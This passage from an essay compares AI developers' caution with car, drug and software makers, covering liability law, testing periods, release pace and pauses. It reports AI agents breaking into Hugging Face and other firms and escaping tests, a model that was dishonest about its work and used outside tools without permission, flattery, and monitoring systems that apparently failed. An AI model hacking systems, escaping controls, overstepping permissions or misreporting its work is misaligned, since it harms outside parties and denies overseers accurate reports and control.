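Careless driving may not explain all of that shortfall. Cautious people are more likely to obey the law and probably crash less often anyway, so their belts save fewer lives than average. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, also warn that neither laboratory tests nor studies of crashes can show how drivers adjust their behaviour, because laboratory tests remove the danger and crash studies leave out drivers who avoided a crash. They trust comparisons of whole states more, though these can answer fewer questions. On this evidence, less careful driving offset some of the benefit of seat belts, but not all of it.

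### When people do offset a safety gain

Racing drivers seem to respond more strongly to safety improvements than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from going faster, which can win them a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes.

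In a review published in 2000, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund suggested that people compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and nobody prevents them. A company that can roll back its own model meets all of these conditions if it is competing to release first and no regulator sets its testing requirements. But a driver who takes too much risk may die, while much of the harm from a faulty AI model falls on people outside the company.

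Car insurance also provides some evidence about that kind of moral hazard. Some American states have adopted "no-fault" insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and are less able to sue the driver who hit them. In 2004 Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Other researchers have found little or no effect. If Cohen and Dehejia are right, reducing drivers' liability made roads more dangerous, unlike requiring seat belts, which made them safer.

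### How quickly software companies repair flaws

Studies of software firms mostly measure how fast the firms release patches, because researchers can see patch dates more easily than the amount of testing before release. In 2010 Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied the effect of making security flaws public, using records from the security site SecurityFocus and from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of flaws. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a company with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of having done so, while one with a 2.5% chance would take about 27.

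The companies also patched severe flaws faster. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that companies patched faster under pressure from legislation, and that they fixed flaws that exposed or corrupted data faster than flaws that made a system unavailable.

These results suggest that companies can often repair products sooner and do so when delay hurts them more. That probably applies to AI developers, whose decisions also involve staff time, lost features and bad publicity. In software security, the fairly settled practice is to give a company a deadline and then publish the flaw. CERT usually allows 45 days. There is no equally settled practice for AI jailbreaks, and publishing one helps attackers immediately if the developer hasn't fixed it.

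Customers have to install many of the patches themselves, and they are often slow to do so. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, tracked the software running the websites of more than 150,000 American firms and other organisations between 2000 and 2018. All of them used Apache, which is free, so the price of an update could not explain delays. Nearly 76% of those with severe flaws had not installed the available fix six months after its release. News that an update repaired a severe flaw did not lead organisations to install it sooner. Those that used cloud hosting updated sooner than others.

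Many users of an open-weight model may ignore a corrected version for just as long, even if they don't want to misuse the old one.

### Whether products are worse at launch

Repair times don't show whether companies test less because they can patch later. *Sell First, Fix Later*, by Arora and colleagues, predicts that they do, but only from a theoretical model. A direct test would compare the launch-day defects of similar products released before and after their makers could update them online. No published study of games or cars appears to have done this.

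Video games are a common example, since most players now download patches automatically. *Studying the Urgent Updates of Popular Games on the Steam Platform* (Lin, Bezemer and Hassan, 2017) examined updates that developers rushed out on Steam, a large online shop for games. In 36% of them, the developers changed the rules of the game. Broken features, crashes and visual errors were among the most common reasons for the rest. Games without online updates presumably had broken features too, but their makers couldn't rush out a repair, so a count of repairs can't show whether quality fell.

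*The costs of buggy game launches are mounting*, an opinion article on GamesIndustry.biz, describes launching unfinished games and fixing them later as standard practice, and argues that the costs now far outweigh the benefit. *Cyberpunk 2077*, released by CD Projekt in December 2020, was an expensive example. It ran so badly on older consoles that Sony offered refunds and removed it from the PlayStation shop for six months. CD Projekt could send out patches throughout and evidently did not finish the game before releasing it, although one famous failure is a poor guide to the average game.

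The evidence on cars is no better. The editor of a British car magazine argues in Barker's *Over-the-air software updates made car manufacturers lazy* that makers rely on later updates to fix problems they should have solved before launch, but he presents this as a theory. DealershipGuy's *58% of owners say software updates make no difference to their vehicle* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm J.D. Power in which about 40% of owners had received a software update. Of these, 27% said it had improved the car and 58% noticed no difference. Owners of premium cars reported 217 problems per 100 vehicles, the most since J.D. Power redesigned the survey in 2022. The rise could come from careless launches, but premium cars also contain more electronics that can go wrong.

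*There's an App (Update) for That* (Leyden, 2019) models how digital distribution changes how often phone apps are updated and what the updates contain. *Quantifying the Impact of Software Updates through First Time Quality* (El Asad, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) measures how software updates affect the quality of cars as they leave a factory. Neither compares how careful companies are with and without the option of fixing a product later. The claim that online updates made launches worse is plausible and many customers believe it, but nobody has measured it well.

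### Whether users check less

Users may also check a chatbot's answers less if they believe that the company monitors it and quickly corrects mistakes. No well-known experiment has varied that belief directly, though several have tested something close to it.

In 2023 Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half worked with a robot that had already inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. Towards the end the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, and those with the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched for about as long and looked over about as much of each board. The people with the robot seem to have paid less attention without noticing it, which would be hard to correct by warning them to check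 carefully.

Better automation can make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a researcher at Harvard, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less time and effort on the applications, and judged them less accurately, than those with a weaker one. In a 2025 survey of 319 office and professional workers by researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, those with more confidence in AI tools reported less critical thinking when they used them. The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

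These findings probably carry over to chatbots, because the participants were doing ordinary checking work and some were using AI. It is less certain that a promise of quick correction would have the same effect as a robot's inspection, since many users don't know how often a developer changes its model. Users who rely on the promise misunderstand what it covers, because a correction comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

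### European liability and update duties

Liability law can make a company bear more of the harm, and in the earlier worked example, bearing more of the harm led to fewer defects. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011), a theoretical analysis, found that how well liability works depends heavily on how much losses differ between customers. Patches could help whether or not losses differed, provided they were cheap for customers to install or for the company to develop.

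The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software used over the internet in that category.

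Under the old directive, a company could usually escape liability if the defect had not existed when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within the company's control. A company that can fix a hosted model quickly therefore has a legal reason to do so. If scientists could have discovered a defect after launch, a company that keeps control of its product also can't rely only on what they knew at launch, although member states may vary this defence.

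A developer that publishes weights gives up control of other people's copies, so it may face less liability for defects that appear later, even though it can't repair those copies. This could create a perverse incentive. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it is unclear how courts will treat a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other products.

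The directive also leaves out much of the harm that AI can do. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company can't use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding them. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so such claims depend mainly on contracts and national law.

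The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products directly rather than through lawsuits. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties take effect, they must sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

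The rule on known flaws matters most for care before launch, because companies can't satisfy it by promising to patch later. But the Act covers connected devices and software that companies supply as products, along with the remote services those products need to work. A chatbot that people use only through a website mostly falls outside it, while a downloadable chatbot app and the servers it relies on may be covered. The Act also deals with cybersecurity, so it would not have required OpenAI to fix GPT-4o's flattery.

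### Chatbots as products in American courts

American product liability law varies by state, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a product liability case proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia had sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas and expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

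In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI cut the planned safety testing of GPT-4o from months to a week so that it could launch before a competitor. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he misused the product. The economic models predict this kind of shortened testing, but the account of it here is one side's claim in a lawsuit.

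In US federal courts, people generally can't use a later safety fix as evidence that a product was defective, because companies might otherwise avoid fixing things for fear of appearing to admit fault. California's courts do not extend this protection to claims that hold a manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. A developer that quickly patches a chatbot after a death may therefore have to explain to a California jury why it could not have made the same change before launch. The EU directive has a narrower rule that a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

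## Whether frontier developers are more cautious or more reckless than past manufacturers

The remaining evidence on whether cheap fixes make AI developers less careful comes from how particular companies have behaved. A fair comparison with Merck or Takata covers what evidence each company required before release, how many people the product reached at launch, how long the company took to act after the first warning, who made it act and what it gave up.

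### Eight cases side by side

| Case | Evidence needed before release | People exposed at launch | First warning to action | Who forced the action | What the firm gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Controlled trials and FDA approval | Few at first, about 20 million Americans over five years | 46 months | Nobody; Merck acted on its own trial | A very profitable drug and $4.85 billion in settlements |
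| Takata airbags | Carmakers certified their own cars | New-car buyers, year by year | 54 months to the first recall | Honda at first, later NHTSA | A $1 billion sentence, then bankruptcy |
| Tesla Autopilot | Tesla certified its own cars | New-car buyers, year by year | 28 months from the start of the investigation | NHTSA | Little beyond a software update |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's own tests | About 500 million weekly users | 2 days after the rollout ended | OpenAI, after users complained | One update |
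| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's own tests, plus voluntary government ones | Up to hundreds of millions | Under 4 days | US government | Nearly 19 days of sales |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | None, as there was no release | No customers, but other companies' systems | 23 days from the June alert | OpenAI, after Hugging Face went public | Two weeks of some training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests | Nobody | Before release | OpenAI | A planned October release |
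| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic's own standard | Nobody | Before training | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

As with cars, and unlike drugs, no American agency has to approve an AI model before it goes on sale.

AI models reach people much faster than cars or drugs do. Exposure is the number of people multiplied by the number of days, so four days of the faulty GPT-4o came to at most 2 billion person-days. A drug that 2 million people take daily would need 1,000 days to reach that total. The real figure was lower, since weekly users don't all use ChatGPT every day. Flattery is also usually less dangerous than a drug that causes heart attacks. Still, a developer that launches to everyone at once loses much of the advantage of correcting quickly.

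After a warning, AI developers acted in days or weeks and the older manufacturers in years. The cost of the remedy explains only part of the difference, since Tesla and OpenAI both had a quick remedy and were still slow to accept or notice that they needed it.

### Shorter tests and late documents

Critics who accuse frontier developers of carelessness most often point to short testing periods. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

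OpenAI's reply is plausible but incomplete. A company that finds defects faster can test for less time and still leave fewer defects in its product, as in the worked example of moral hazard. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of, and none of those tests caught GPT-4o's flattery that same month.

Companies have also released models before, or without, publishing documents that describe their safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in late August, although an adviser said at the time that the company had tested for dangerous abilities. These cases are evidence about disclosure more than about testing. Carmakers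 don't publish their crash tests before a launch either, but NHTSA can buy a car and crash-test it.

Disclosure had improved in at least one case by October 2026, when OpenAI itself published the drawbacks of its GPT-6 Luna update.

### The pace of releases

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Together, the two companies released at least seven models in 13 weeks, about one every two weeks.

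Releasing models quickly can be cautious if each change is small, as Robert Trager said of iterative deployment. But this approach works badly for harms that appear slowly. If a model's effect on lonely users takes three months to appear, about six newer models will be out by then, and hardly anyone will still be using the model that developers learn about.

Development inside the companies is moving faster too. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed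 most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. It also learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He may well be right, but outsiders still have to take a central fact about the company's risk largely on trust.

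*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic crosses it when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's interval includes values above and below two, so the benchmark estimate alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the company judges its own compliance.

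In an earlier outside review in May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It removed that promise in February 2026. The company says it will still keep to it if it has a substantial lead over its rivals, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

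Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its promise would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened. He argued that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would lose its credibility on risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise such policies, gave a different reason, writing that the old commitments pressured staff to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments because an honest answer might have halted the company.

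As Karnofsky points out, a promise that is very expensive to keep can corrupt the measurements it depends on. This also happens in older industries, as Takata's false test data showed. The usual remedy is to have someone else take the measurements, but Anthropic changed its promise before it had that in place.

Kaplan's argument is the one about rivals who would publish anyway, applied to a whole company. It has the same weakness, because every leading developer can say this about the others. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted the logic but objected that Anthropic wrote in its policy that it "cannot" make commitments it simply won't make.

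Dropping the pledge made Anthropic less cautious than it had promised to be. Anthropic compares better with past manufacturers, because Merck and Takata never promised to stop making anything. The pledge was unusual, and without it Anthropic is about as free as a carmaker to decide when a product is ready.

### Training pauses and a cancelled release

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, after two incidents of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies. Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an escape from a test and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitors alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves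 the alert in that time.

OpenAI had described this system before the escape on 20 September. If California's attorney general is right about how long that run continued, the automatic pause either did not cover it or did not work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing and that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

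OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of care, since it came before any customer had the model. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with hard tasks, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and giving up too easily. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

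After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people even debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision there, but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices.

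Past manufacturers cancelled products too. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, because they fail the trials or the company loses confidence in them. One withheld model in a year of frequent releases is a low rate by comparison. Withholding it also cost its developer little, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.2 reached paying users in November.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

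Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published an essay on slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the industry must slow down enough to navigate the coming period safely. He proposes a law with mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company and limits on how quickly companies may use new models to build the next ones. He also lists what Anthropic has done without a law:

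- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and limited the use of one model by its own staff.
- It has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable.

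News reports partly confused the delay in training with the pause in general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay in the model's release, but they apply to the start of training. The pause in general release has no stated end date.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

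*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a very different figure. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the pretraining delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei is counting lost position in a race, whereas Lifland is counting lost progress, and research continues during the delay. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research is continuing, and he expects it to make up some of the lost time but by no means all (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

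If research runs at 1.9 times the old speed, as METR estimates, a year produces about 47 weeks of extra progress. Even if Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, it would have lost what would have been about 11 weeks of progress at the old speed, less than a quarter of that gain.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait matters more, because it recurs. If Anthropic trained such a model every two months, its newest model would be unavailable for this research for 12 weeks a year, though older models could still help. He estimates that keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Both delay estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown agreed with China.

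Other critics doubt that anyone can check the steps. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Evaluators from METR and other organisations could in principle check, because Anthropic has let them embed with "employee-like access". But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies are giving evaluators less access than that phrase suggests, to protect their intellectual property. Others object to Anthropic's whole strategy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

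The company reassigned staff as well as changing dates. Amodei said that dozens of technical staff had moved from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Reassigning staff is harder to reverse than changing a date, and its effects would show up in the company's output.

### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion to its value.

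This does not show that investors now reward companies for being careful. An event study needs a day on which only one relevant thing happened, but Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The delay was not entirely new either. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, so some investors had known for weeks.

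The rise does make it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. They had little reason to, since the products that earn money stayed on sale. Merck's shares, by contrast, fell when it withdrew a drug that people were buying.

### What cheap correction can explain

If easy correction makes companies careless, they would take less care with products they can fix than with products they can't. OpenAI did this in 2025. It launched the hosted GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but tested gpt-oss for worst-case risks before publishing the weights. Z.ai was similarly careful with the weights of GLM-5.3. These comparisons are useful because each is within one company, but they are uneven. A routine update would get less testing than a new model anyway, and most publishers of open weights don't test for worst-case risks at all.

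The low cost of correcting a model might instead make it easier for companies to stop. The GPT-4o rollback and the decision on GPT-6.1 both fit this. A carmaker that cancels a new car has a factory tooled to build it and dealers expecting it, while OpenAI could go on selling the previous version. But the low cost matters only if somebody believes there is a danger, and it did not lead OpenAI to end its hacking tests after the warnings of June and early July 2026.

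How cautious developers are may depend on whether they could repair the harm. Most of the expensive precautions of 2026 address harms that no company can undo, such as stolen weights and help with hacking. Developers are more tolerant of flaws in a model's ordinary behaviour. For example, OpenAI released the October update to GPT-6 Luna although it scored lower on mental health questions than the version it replaced.

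This explanation fits the cases best, but companies seem to be most careful about irreversible harm that is large enough to threaten the company, rather than all harm that victims can't recover from. A person in distress who acts on a bad answer may never recover, and the next update won't help them. The company in the worked example on moral hazard also overlooked this kind of harm.

### Other causes

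OpenAI and Anthropic could correct hosted models as easily in 2025 as in 2026, so ease of correction can't explain why they behaved differently in the two years. The pauses have several other possible causes.

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's followed its own breaches. Both companies were reacting to incidents, as car and drug makers usually have. Amodei's November delay is an exception by his own account, though it came after a summer in which models from several developers had broken out of tests.

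Competition discourages caution. It was Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge in February. It could also limit how long any pause lasts, since a company that stops for six months may lose its customers.

The politics of AI changed quickly in the autumn. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Johnson writes that voters' anger at AI partly shaped the midterm election, and that Democrats promised to make regulating AI a priority in the new Congress. A company that expects a law has reason to show what a reasonable one would look like, and perhaps to influence which one passes.

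Anthropic's stock market listing could have made it more cautious or more reckless. Investors want growth, but a company must describe its risks in its prospectus, and a false statement there has legal consequences. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anybody timed them. With so many warnings and so many of these events in one year, some would have coincided by chance.

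### What a handful of cases can settle

The eight cases differ in law, product, year, regulator and the cost of a fix, and eight cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

The publicly known cases are a biased sample. Companies announce their pauses, while shortened tests usually become public through a leak. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Without that inquiry, Google would have looked more careful than it was. For past manufacturers the bias runs the other way, because failures such as Vioxx and Takata are famous and many careful recalls are forgotten.

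A public pause is weaker evidence of a company's character the more reasons a careless company would have to announce one. Suppose a careful developer would have had an 80% chance of announcing something like Anthropic's November steps, and a careless one facing the same incidents and politics would have had a 50% chance. Someone who had thought the company equally likely to be careful or careless should then put the chance that it is careful at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. These probabilities are invented, but no realistic values would make one announcement decisive.

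Behaviour that costs developers more or attracts less publicity would be better evidence. Developers could publish how many hours they tested each model and how many serious faults they found after launch, for both hosted and open-weight models, so that outsiders could see whether the two kinds differ. There will be a smaller test in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay then if it is not satisfied with its progress. An extension would bring much less publicity than the original announcement and would cost the company more.
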